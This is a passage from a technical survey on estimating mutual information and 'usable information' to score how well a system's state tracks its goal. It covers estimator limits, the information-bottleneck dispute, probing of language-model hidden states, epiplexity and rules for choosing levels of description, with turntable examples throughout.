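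The method's resolution is automatically finer where there are more runs. In every case that Kraskov and colleagues tested, the average estimate for unrelated variables was zero to within statistical error. They conjectured that this holds in general but had no proof. The method works much better than the plug-in estimator for an unreliable device, but it needs a meaningful distance between states, which is hard to define for text or photographs.

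For such data, researchers often train a neural network to distinguish real pairs of goal and state from mismatched ones. The better the network does, the more information the pairs must share, so its performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information. SAMI used a bound of this type to compare responses with constitutions. A poorly trained network gives a low bound even when the true information is high. The most common version, InfoNCE, also has an upper limit because the network must pick the real partner from a set of candidates. With 64 candidates, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tests a modified version, InfoNCE-anchor, on numerical data, images and film reviews with between 2 and 10 bits of true information. With batches of 64, InfoNCE-anchor followed the true values more closely than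 the other trained estimators in the comparison.

### What a sample can guarantee

Some limits apply to every estimator. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that turns N samples into a lower bound and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. They proved that, with at least 50 samples, such a method will almost always (with probability 0.96 or more) return at most

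2 ln N + 5 nats

even if the true information is far higher. With 200 runs the limit is about 22 bits, which doesn't matter for a turntable with 16 positions. With a million runs it is about 47 bits, and guaranteeing 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion. That does matter for text and images, which can share hundreds of bits.

The proof relies on the fact that you can't tell from a small sample how many rare values exist. Suppose someone draws N photographs and never sees the same one twice. The photographs may come from an endless supply or from a list whose length is a large multiple of N², since repeats are unlikely in either case. The entropy of the list is at most the logarithm of its length, which is 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that reliably avoids overestimating the list's entropy therefore can't return more than this for the endless supply, because neither sample is likely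 to contain repeats. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to methods that reliably avoid overestimating mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE, a popular trained estimator, needs only a moderate number of samples.

The theorem covers methods that assume nothing about the distribution, but someone testing a system's response to goals often draws the goals at random from a known list. The tester then knows H(G) exactly and needs only an upper bound on H(G|S) to get a lower bound on the score. Any program that predicts the goal from the state provides one, because its average logarithmic loss on new runs is at least H(G|S), apart from sampling error. McAllester and Stratos point out that the theorem's limit doesn't apply to upper bounds of this kind. When neither entropy is known, they suggest estimating both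 in this way and subtracting, although the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound on the score.

### Recent comparisons

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, found no method that was best everywhere. It tested nearest-neighbour estimators, networks trained to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones, and estimators built on diffusion models (networks that learn to remove noise from data). The tests used artificial data and real images paired so that the true mutual information was known.

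When the data had few dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the networks trained on pairs and needed far less computing. Those networks worked with as few as 500 samples when the variables shared little information, but they fell well short when the variables shared a lot. In one test, where pairs of handwritten digits shared 5 nats of information through their brightness, two of these networks had errors of 2.3 and 3.5 nats, compared with 0.9 for the best diffusion method. These networks also failed on raw colour photographs, but they were almost exact once another network had compressed each photograph to a short list of numbers. That result is encouraging, but the compressed photographs shared information only through the class of object they showed, which makes the task close to ordinary classification.

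Renaming the states can also change an estimate, even though the true score stays the same. Foresti and colleagues gave the diffusion method two data sets with 64 dimensions per variable and 128 nats of information. The second was the first with every coordinate put on a different scale, which loses no information. The method estimated about 100 nats for the first and 50 for the second. An estimator's errors therefore won't necessarily cancel when it is used to compare two systems whose states have different distributions.

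### The dispute over compression in neural networks

Estimation error and the choice of partition both became issues in a long argument about how neural networks learn. A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which outputs a number called an activation. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby trained a small network and tracked how much information each layer's activations carried about the input and about the correct label. Information about the label rose, and then information about the input fell during a long second phase of training, which they called compression. Many researchers adopted the idea that networks perform well on new data because they discard irrelevant details of the input.

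The network's inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits. Its hidden layers used tanh, which squeezes activations between −1 and 1, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 bins. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They used 100 bins and saw no compression. They argued that the earlier result came from tanh, because training pushes many tanh activations close to −1 or 1, where they fall into the same bins.

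Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount the argument in the public reviews of Saxe's paper. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe's group tried two other estimators, including Kraskov's, and still found no compression. Another group then tested the disputed example with its own estimator and found compression.

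### Infinite values, clustering and added noise

The quantity both sides were trying to estimate doesn't change during training, so a better estimator couldn't have settled their argument. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) points out that a tanh network without noise almost always gives different inputs different activations, even if the differences are tiny. If the inputs are continuous, the mutual information is infinite, as it was for the noiseless turntable that could stop at any angle. If there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is always ln(4,096), which is about 8.3 nats, or 12 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the original network's curves with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened out at 8.3 nats.

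The falling curves still reflected a real change, because the binned score is a usable measure of clustering even though it is a poor estimate of mutual information. The input fully determines the activations of a noiseless network, so the score equals the entropy of the binned activations, which is high when activations are spread over many bins and low when they crowd into a few. During training, inputs with the same label came to produce similar activations, which lowered the score. Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed this clustering without using bins, by measuring the distances between activations directly.

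A score that depends on the analyst's description can therefore still track something real, but the analyst has to identify it by some other means, as Goldfeld and colleagues did with distances. The bins also have to suit the network. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits, even two bins per unit put nearly all of 10,000 images in different cells, so the binned score stayed at its maximum and did not reflect the clustering.

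Goldfeld and colleagues also made the mutual information itself finite by adding a small random number to every hidden unit's output, in training and in use. Suppose a random jolt, typically about one degree, moves a turntable before each reading. The perfect turntable from the previous section then scores about 6.4 bits instead of infinity, and the nearly seized one almost 0.

The amount of noise affects the result, as bin width does. In one example, a single tanh unit had to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. With little noise, the information rose as training moved the four outputs apart, then dipped each time the output for one of −3, −1 and 1 merged with the others. With more noise, those three outputs were never distinguishable, so the information only rose and the unit showed no compression.

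Noise is less arbitrary than binning if it is part of how the system works, because it then limits what later layers can use as well as what the analyst sees. Modest noise did little harm in the digit classifier, which made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1 and 86 with 0.2. At 0.5 it made 2,200. Noise that an analyst adds only when measuring a finished system is just another choice about how to describe that system.

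With noise added, the small tanh network did compress, and its information changed along with the clustering. But a version trained to keep its weights evenly balanced hardly compressed at all, and it classified 98% of new inputs correctly, compared with 97% for the version that compressed. This is evidence against the idea that networks need compression to generalise. Such measurements require many samples. The team's theorem called for 4 billion to keep the error acceptable, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

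Lorenzen and colleagues instead trained networks whose activations could each take only 256 values. Unlike in binning, the rounding happens inside the network, so later layers receive the rounded values. For the original task, they could calculate the information exactly. Compression appeared in the output layer of every network and in the last hidden layer of the tanh network, but in no hidden layer of the ReLU network. Binning alone therefore doesn't explain the original finding, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it isn't universal. When Lorenzen and colleagues binned ordinary networks, 30 bins reproduced the 2017 result and 100 bins reproduced the 2018 result. Using 30 bins on the ReLU network gave an impossible result, in which later layers appeared to contain more information about the label than the earlier layers that fed them.

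### Findings since 2025

Nothnagel and Geiger doubt that mutual-information estimates are reliable even for the rounded networks. A layer of eight units with 256 values each has about 10¹⁹ possible states, and they calculate that a reliable estimate would take around 10³⁵ samples. This objection doesn't apply to the original task, because its 4,096 strings are all the possible inputs and Lorenzen and colleagues could calculate the score exactly. The objection is fair for their experiments on handwritten digits, which used only a sample of all possible handwriting.

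Nothnagel and Geiger therefore used units with only two possible outputs, and mostly studied layers of ten units or fewer. They trained 375 networks on four data sets. In most of the networks, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak, but this drop didn't consistently go with better performance. The rank correlation between a layer's information and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and the network's design. One likely reason is that a layer can lose information by discarding either irrelevant details or details needed for the task.

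Other work supports the link with clustering. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the loss of irrelevant information late in training is connected to a fall in variation among inputs of the same class. The choice of estimator still matters. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that binning and a smoothing-based method led to different interpretations of the same image-recognition networks, although they agreed on a language model.

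*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tries to take the partition from the network itself. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and acts as a single linear function within each one. The region an input falls in is a discrete variable that the analyst doesn't have to define, so its mutual information with the label is finite. But larger networks have so many regions that nearly every sample gets its own, and the estimate then approaches its maximum whether or not the network has learned anything. Merging regions with similar linear functions reduces this problem, but the analyst then has to choose a similarity threshold.

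The dispute also extends to large language models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 during training. Information about the input rose and then slowly fell, much as in the small network of 2017. A 32-billion-parameter version did the same, but a 1-billion-parameter version showed no sustained compression. Their estimator divides each activation vector among a set of random directions, giving more weight to those closer to the vector's own direction. This works like binning with soft edges, so the values depend on the number of directions and how soft the edges are.

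Conklin and colleagues keep the text sample fixed so that they can compare models, and they don't claim to measure the true entropy of the activations. They divided the information about the output by the information about the input, and across 47 models this ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The benchmarks weren't used to calculate the ratio, so the correlation is good evidence that the ratio reflects something useful about the models. The correlation doesn't identify what that is, and clustering is only one candidate.

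## Counting only the information a limited reader can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited skill and computing time could learn from the state. By that standard, intercepted messages in an ordinary cipher contain as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, because enough computing would break the cipher. People watching a turntable and programs inspecting a neural network are far more limited, so some researchers define the measure relative to a particular reader's abilities.

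### A reader with a fixed set of rules

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information through a prediction game. A reader sees the state and assigns a probability to each possible goal. The loss in that run is −log₂ of the probability given to the actual goal, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/16 costs 4. The reader can only use rules from a fixed family, V. H_V(G|S) is the lowest average loss that rules in V can achieve when the reader sees the state, and H_V(G) is the lowest they can achieve without it. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues call predictive V-information, is the difference:

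I_V(S→G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G|S)

The family V has to meet one condition, called "optional ignorance". If a rule in V can give certain probabilities, V must also contain a rule that gives those same probabilities whatever the state is. Seeing the state therefore can't make the best prediction available in V worse, so usable information is never negative.

If V contains every possible rule, the best one gives the true probabilities, and usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with bell-curve errors of a fixed width, usable information is the variance in the goal that a linear regression explains. In the previous section, a program that predicted the goal from the state gave a lower bound on the score, and its weaknesses were a source of error. Usable information is defined relative to V, so the limits of V are not a source of error here.

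Device E stops at a random even position if the command was in the first half of the circle, and at a random odd one if it was in the second. Suppose the reader only wants to know which half the command was in. An unrestricted reader checks whether the position is even and gets the full 1 bit. Now suppose the reader can only choose one threshold between 0 and 15, and give one set of probabilities below it and another above it. A threshold in the middle is useless, because each side contains four even and four odd positions. The best threshold separates position 0 from all the others (separating 15 works equally well). In one run out of 16 the turntable stops at 0, and the reader knows that the command was in the first half. In the other runs, seven even and eight odd positions remain possible, which leaves 0.997 bits of uncertainty. The reader therefore gets

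1 − (15/16) × 0.997 ≈ 0.07 bits

Device B, which stops at a random position in the commanded half, gives the opposite result:

| What the reader can use | Device B | Device E |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the position | 1 bit | 0.07 bits |
| Whether the position is even or odd | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Any rule | 1 bit | 1 bit |

### Direction and processing

Mutual information is the same in both directions, but usable information can differ. Suppose the threshold reader is told which half Device E's command was in and has to predict the stopping position. A threshold separates the two halves, and each leaves eight equally likely positions, so uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 3. The reader therefore gets 1 bit about the position from the command, but only 0.07 bits about the command from the position. Cryptography relies on extreme cases of this asymmetry, functions that are easy to compute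 but very hard to reverse. A tester therefore has to choose a direction. An observer who wants to infer a machine's goal needs I_V(S→G), while an operator who wants to know what a command will do needs I_V(G→S).

Processing can also raise usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it can't raise mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, since a person can learn far more from the decrypted text than from the encrypted one. Similarly, if the turntable is renumbered so that the even positions come first, the threshold reader gets 1 bit from Device E instead of 0.07, because the renumbering does some of the processing the reader would otherwise need to do. The same change lowers what the reader gets from Device B from 1 bit to 0.31. The mutual information stays at 1 bit for both devices. In the example of the two registers that hold a random key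 and an encrypted command, a reader who can only add up weighted digits gets 0 bits from the registers, but gets all 4 bits if someone first computes their exclusive-or.

Restricting the rules also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from samples is probably close to the true value if the family of rules isn't too flexible and its probabilities stay within fixed limits. The error bound is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it. McAllester and Stratos's limit doesn't rule this out, because it concerns lower bounds on the full mutual information. But a flexible family can still fit chance patterns in the data, and a very simple one can miss a real relationship.

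### Hidden states that identify the prompt

The distinction between total and usable information matters most inside language models. A model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for each token (a word or part of a word). Many of the model's operations can give the same output for different inputs, so hidden states might seem to lose some of the information in the prompt.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, almost surely no two different prompts lead to the same hidden state at the last token. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for models that generate text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The model's operations must be real analytic (very smooth) functions of its parameters. The developers must draw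 the initial parameters from a continuous distribution and train for a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the same property of real analytic functions as Harwood, Faustino and Altair's proof about optimal policies. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a real analytic function of the parameters. Some parameters separate the two prompts, so the distance is zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. Random initial parameters therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same final hidden state. Training preserves this result because a training step can't map a region with volume into a set without any.

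In exceptional cases, different prompts produce the same hidden state. If someone gives two tokens exactly the same initial vector, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Every real computer also rounds numbers, which breaks the assumption of smoothness. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, which is fewer than the number of possible 4,000-token prompts with a vocabulary of 128,000. Some of those prompts must therefore share a hidden state.

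Collisions, where two different prompts produce the same hidden state, are unlikely to turn up by accident. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each model and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and checked more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even after rounding activations to 8 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that reconstructed 20-token prompts perfectly from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the hidden states for every token. The last token's hidden state is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for using it alone to future work.

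Suppose a tester writes one of 16 equally likely goals into the prompt and uses the exact hidden state as the state variable. The hidden state identifies the prompt, and the prompt contains the goal, so the score is 4 bits whether the model pursues the goal, ignores it, or is untrained with random parameters. The hidden state records the goal, as the dial on the control panel does, but it is much harder to leave out of the measurement because the model also uses it to compute its output.

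### The argument over probing

Researchers usually study hidden states by training probes, small models that predict some property from those states. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, for example, they may conclude that the hidden states encode parts of speech. Many researchers preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task by itself.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected that preference. If probing means estimating mutual information, the best probe is the most accurate one, since it gives the tightest lower bound. But they also showed that the true value is trivial. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they contain at most as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and exactly as much if no two sentences share the same hidden states. They assumed this uniqueness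 for BERT, an older language model, and concluded that looking for syntax in its hidden states was, in this sense, "nonsensical".

Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show that trained probes can rank representations differently from true mutual information. They compared BERT's vectors, which depend on the whole sentence, with fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word. In English, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and a trained probe had 0.39 bits of uncertainty left with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. In Turkish the order reversed, with 0.23 bits left for fastText and 0.36 for BERT. BERT's vector also identifies the word, so its true mutual information with part of speech can't be lower than fastText's. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and urged others to define how easily a reader can extract information.

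Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that mutual information was never the goal of probing. Giving every sentence a unique serial number would preserve all of its information, but nobody would find the number as useful as BERT's vectors. They treated a probe's score as an estimate of usable information, and the choice of V, the family of probes, as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. A linear probe, for instance, tests whether the property is available through weighted sums. This convincingly answers the charge of triviality, but it means that a probe's score depends on both the hidden states and the family of probes.

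Hewitt and colleagues also measure what a hidden state adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and hidden state together, then subtract one score from the other. In ELMo, another older model, hidden states from the first layer seemed to provide 0.04 bits more about parts of speech than those from the second when each was simply compared with the baseline. When the probe on the hidden state also received the baseline, the gap halved to 0.02 bits, so much of the first layer's apparent advantage was information that the word itself already provided.

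This method can sometimes separate Device D from a seized turntable, which ordinary conditioning on the dial can't do. If the dial shows its setting in a cipher the reader can't break, the position adds 4 usable bits for Device D and 0 for the seized turntable. If the reader can understand the dial, the difference disappears.

### Goals that a probe can find

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to look for a goal directly. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square. They then used probes to predict what each square contained from the model's hidden states. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of squares and a small neural network for 75.7%. Both probes read the same hidden states, so these contained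 information that the linear probe could not extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information but low usable information.

The neural-network probe reconstructed about 75% of the map before the model reasoned about its move and 60% afterwards. A different probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. If the hidden states identify the whole text at both times, their mutual information with the goal square can't have changed, so only a score that counts what a limited reader can use could detect this shift.

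Arghal and colleagues found some evidence that the decoded maps matter to the model's actions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe decoded. They also replaced hidden states with ones from runs where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. But doing this in a single layer, at the tokens the probes read, did not change the model's actions. The actions changed only when they replaced the states in all layers at once, and only at certain tokens. So a probe can decode a goal from hidden states even when replacing those states does not change the model's behaviour.

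The model's own answers are another way to read its state, and they don't always agree with a probe. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports that a linear probe found information about which words are stressed that the model didn't give when asked. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports the opposite for a test of which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish, where the model's own answers were more accurate than any probe. The best probe reached 83.8% accuracy, only 6.4 points above a baseline that used no information about the particular dish.

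### Epiplexity

Restricting the reader to a family of rules limits what the reader can do, but it doesn't account for the effort of finding a good rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include some of that effort by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. By this measure, a probe scores worse if it needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

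Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a similar idea to data in general. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to a data set X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. For the best program, this number is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random. The length of the best program is the "epiplexity", which measures how much structure an observer can extract within the time limit.

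A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string of digits. The string's ordinary entropy can't exceed the length of the seed. But if the generator is secure, an observer without the seed can't distinguish the string from a truly random one in any reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length, while its epiplexity is close to constant.

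Researchers can't search all programs, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of two methods adds up how far the loss at each training step lies above the final loss. The more rigorous method encodes how one network learns from another. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, though the two tend to rank data sets similarly.

In one experiment, networks had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Each update set every cell to 0 or 1 based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict the result, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low. Under rule 54, they kept improving, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are almost equally short and take the same amount of computing to run.

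The order of the data also affected epiplexity, though it doesn't affect ordinary information. Networks trained on chess games acquired more structure when the final board came before the moves than when it came after. They were also better at evaluating positions later, and equally good at chess puzzles. Among natural data sets, web text had more epiplexity than chess games or small photographs, and over 99% of the information in the photographs was random. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with a particular task. More computing doesn't always raise epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, it rose until the network had enough computing power to simulate every update, then dropped abruptly because a short program could now do the job.

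Epiplexity is not a goal-tracking score, since it is defined without a goal. But Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, which could measure the complexity of the rule a reader needs to infer the goal from the state. For Device E, the rule is short, because the reader only has to check whether the position is even. Suppose a designer instead picked at random which eight positions go with the first half. That device would also have 1 bit of mutual information with the commanded half, but there are 12,870 ways to pick the positions, so the reader's program would need about 14 extra bits to specify which one was used. Knowing the positions saves 1 bit per run, so the savings offset the extra bits only after about 14 runs.

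### Ten models and their answers

Some work relates information to ability using only a model's answers, without its hidden states. In *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, Qian (2026) tested ten language models from five families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on sorting requests by intent, answering multiple-choice questions and classifying topics. Qian counted how often the model gave each label for each correct label, and calculated the mutual information between the two from these counts. Across the 30 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between mutual information and accuracy was 0.977, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.916 to 0.996.

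Much of that correlation is arithmetic, because both numbers come from the same table. Modirshanechi and colleagues proved a minimum for the information at each level of accuracy. With four equally common labels, it is 0.21 bits at 50% accuracy, 0.96 bits at 80% and 1.37 bits at 90%, so information has to be high when accuracy is high. A model that consistently swaps labels can still have high information and low accuracy. The result shows that these models rarely made such mistakes. It doesn't show that information is a better measure of ability than accuracy, or that it explains ability. In a later test on programming, six models had similar accuracies, between 35% and 47%, and the correlation was an inconclusive 0.43.

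Qian also fitted a table of probabilities on some questions and used it to predict the correct labels of others from the model's answers. The average gain from seeing the answer estimates the information usable by a reader who looks answers up in a table. In a pilot with 100 questions, the weakest model scored 1.28 nats when Qian calculated information from all the questions, but 0.92 on questions held out from the fitting. Across the 30 combinations, the gain rose by 0.935 for each unit of mutual information, which is good evidence that the tables also worked on new questions. However, the models' goal was always to give the correct label and only the questions varied, so the study measured how well the models recognised the right answer, not how closely they followed different goals.

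### Choosing the reader

The best reason to choose a particular V is that someone or something will read the state that way. If the next machine on a production line has a single sensor that detects whether a part is left or right of a wall, V should contain only single-threshold rules, and Device E is almost useless to that machine. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes the same approach for neural networks, where a probe meant to measure what a component could use should have that component's architecture. This makes the choice of V much less arbitrary, but it doesn't show what the component does use.

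A tester can also build the meaning of success into V. Suppose the reader can treat the turntable's position only as a sign of the matching command. Each rule gives that command a probability of at least 1/16 and divides the rest equally among the other 15 commands. The reader may also ignore the position. Device D then scores 4 bits. Device C, which always stops opposite the command, scores 0, although its mutual information is also 4 bits. Device A scores 1.05 bits, the floor for its success rate. The score separates obedience from consistent disobedience, but only because it depends solely on the success rate, which the tester could have reported directly.

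An arbitrary choice of V can decide the result. A tester who prefers Device B can choose a threshold rule, and one who prefers Device E can choose an odd-even rule. Adding a single tailor-made rule to V can let a reader extract all the information in an encrypted state. Choosing the rule after seeing the data is even worse. There are 65,536 ways to assign the 16 positions to the two halves. If a broken turntable stops at ten different positions in ten runs, 64 of those assignments fit every run perfectly.

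*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) praises usable information for putting many comparisons on a common scale of bits. That works when the same reader examines different states, but it can mislead when the readers differ. For example, if a linear probe gets 2 bits from one model's hidden states and a neural network gets 3 from another's, the first model might still score higher if the same probe, of either kind, read both.

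## Rules for preferring one description over another

A tester can defend a family of rules by pointing to a machine that will use them to read the state. Often no such machine exists, so the choice of variables and partition needs another defence. Physicists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have proposed several rules for choosing them, but these rules lead to different partitions even for a turntable.

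### States that predict their own future

Physicists usually describe a gas by a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. A macrostate is the set of all molecular arrangements that share the same values of those quantities. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore ask whether macrostates are facts about the gas or only reflect what people can measure. They point out that if entropy were just a measure of ignorance, an ice cube would melt because someone had lost track of its molecules. But if macrostates were purely objective, there should be one correct set of them, yet physicists successfully describe the same fluid both by its overall averages and by its local densities.

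Shalizi and Moore start with the variables an observer can measure and wants to predict. They then group together all histories of measurements that give the same probabilities for future measurements, and call these groups causal states. Sometimes the observer has to add a variable. For example, an object's position doesn't predict its next position, but position and velocity together do if the velocity is constant. In other cases the observer can drop a distinction. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals are the same at both ends, so recording which end points up doesn't improve any prediction. The result is the coarsest partition that keeps all the predictive information about the original measurements, and there is only one such partition for each initial choice of variables.

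Suppose a turntable with 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15, drifts after stopping. Each minute it stays put with probability 3/4 and slips forward one position with probability 1/4. Someone who wants to predict which half of the circle it will be in needs to know more than the present half, because a turntable at 7 may cross into the second half within a minute and a turntable at 3 can't. The coarsest partition that separates the halves, and in which the current cell is enough to give the probabilities for the next cell, is the full set of 16 positions. Predicting whether the position will be even or odd takes only two cells, even and odd, because the chance of a change is 1/4 at every position.

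This affects how long a goal-tracking score stays valid. Suppose one drifting turntable stops at 0 when the command is in the first half and at 8 when it is in the second, while another stops at 7 and 15. If we record only which half each turntable is in, both score 1 bit when they stop. A minute later the first still scores 1 bit, but the second has fallen to 0.19 because a single slip takes it across a boundary. If we instead record only whether the position is even or odd, the scores of two turntables that start out alike can't diverge in this way.

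The observer chooses the question, and the physics then determines the partition. Shalizi and Moore accept that this leaves the choice of question open, writing that "Nature has no preferred questions".

### Several closed levels in one system

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for every level at which a system is self-contained. They compare such levels to software, since the sum that a program computes depends on the numbers it adds and not on the details of the transistors. Let X be the detailed process and Z a coarser version of it. Z is informationally closed if

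I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

A description Z is closed when knowing the details doesn't help predict Z. On the drifting turntable, knowing whether the position is even or odd gives 0.19 bits about whether it will be even or odd a minute later, and knowing the exact position gives the same 0.19 bits, so even/odd is closed. Knowing which half the position is in gives 0.80 bits about which half it will be in next, but knowing the exact position gives 0.90, and a record of earlier halves can't make up the whole difference. Halves are therefore not closed, although they are much easier to predict than even/odd.

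Rosas and colleagues define two further kinds of closure:

- Causal closure compares two ways of grouping histories by what they imply for the future of Z, one using the histories of X and the other only those of Z. It holds if the two sets of groups match one to one, so that every difference that matters to Z is visible in Z itself.
- Computational closure holds if merging the causal states of X gives the causal states of Z, so that a simplified model of X also works as a model of Z.

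Causal and informational closure are provably equivalent. For levels that merge present states, informational closure also guarantees computational closure, but computational closure does not always guarantee informational closure. The causal interpretation requires X to include everything relevant. If it doesn't, the causal states are only the best guess the data allow.

Many levels of one system can meet the closure requirement. In one of their examples, a walker moves at random around a network of tightly connected communities, and its exact location, its community and the size of that community are all closed levels. On the drifting turntable, the present cell predicts the next cell as well as the exact position does in exactly five partitions: the 16 single positions, the eight pairs of opposite positions, the four groups of positions spaced four apart, even/odd, and one cell containing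 everything. If Device D is read as soon as it stops, it scores 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 bits in these partitions, respectively. The requirement excludes all but five of more than ten billion partitions, but those five still cover the whole range of possible scores.

Some levels that pass are useless. A single cell always passes, and so does pure noise, because nothing helps to predict it. If the turntable slipped half the time instead of a quarter, even/odd would be a new coin toss every minute and would still be closed. Rosas and colleagues identify such levels by counting causal states, since noise has only one. They treat the remaining levels as a map of the system and don't try to pick a best one. They also note that the causal states of a large system are difficult to estimate from data.

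Shalizi and Moore suggest comparing levels by the share of information in the present state that helps predict the future. For the energy of a cubic centimetre of argon, measured every millisecond, the share is 28.9 of 33.3 bits, or 87%. For the complete microscopic state, it is only about half, even over a nanosecond. They say that a coarser level "emerges" if its share is higher than that of the finer level. But on the drifting turntable, the share is 80% for single positions and 19% for even/odd, so the finest of the closed partitions would score best on this test. The result also depends on the interval between measurements. Over a millisecond, the argon's microscopic state would predict almost none of its own future.

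### Maximising over every grain

In integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, the observer does not choose the level of description. The theory holds that the amount of consciousness in a physical system equals a quantity, Φ (phi), which is supposed to be as independent of observers as mass is. Calculating Φ requires a grain, which specifies which units to count, how long a time step lasts and which states of each unit to merge.

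For each grain, the analyst calculates how much the present state reveals about the previous one, assuming all previous states were equally likely. The analyst then cuts the system into parts, treats the parts as independent and measures how much the result changes. The cut that changes the result least gives Φ for that grain. The system's overall Φ is the highest Φ at any grain.

Applying the same idea to a goal-tracking score doesn't work well. Maximising the number of bits always leads to the finest partition, because merging states can't raise the score. Maximising the score as a share of its highest possible value gives odd results. For Device A, the best partition divides the circle into arcs of five, five and six positions. It scores about 88%, slightly more than the 87.5% for halves, and all 16 placements of the arcs tie. For Device B, the best partition is the two halves. Device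 D scores 100% with every partition of more than one cell, so the rule can't choose between them. Each device would also get its own partition, which would make their scores hard to compare.

*The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) examines version 3.0 of integrated information theory, which was current at the time. The time needed to compute Φ for a single grain grows faster than exponentially with the number of components, and there are infinitely many grains to search. Researchers had calculated Φ only for toy systems with a handful of components. Barrett and Mediano acknowledge that the theory's supporters could reply that a system can have a maximum even if no outside observer can compute it. That reply is fair, since a soap film settles into a shape of minimal area without anyone solving the equations. But it requires Φ to have a definite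 value, and Barrett and Mediano give three reasons to doubt that it does.

In integrated information theory, Φ depends on distances between states. For units that are either on or off, the theory counts how many units differ. For units with more values, an analyst could add up the differences, take the straight-line distance or use only the largest difference, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. In simulations of variants of Φ, such choices greatly changed the results even for small systems.

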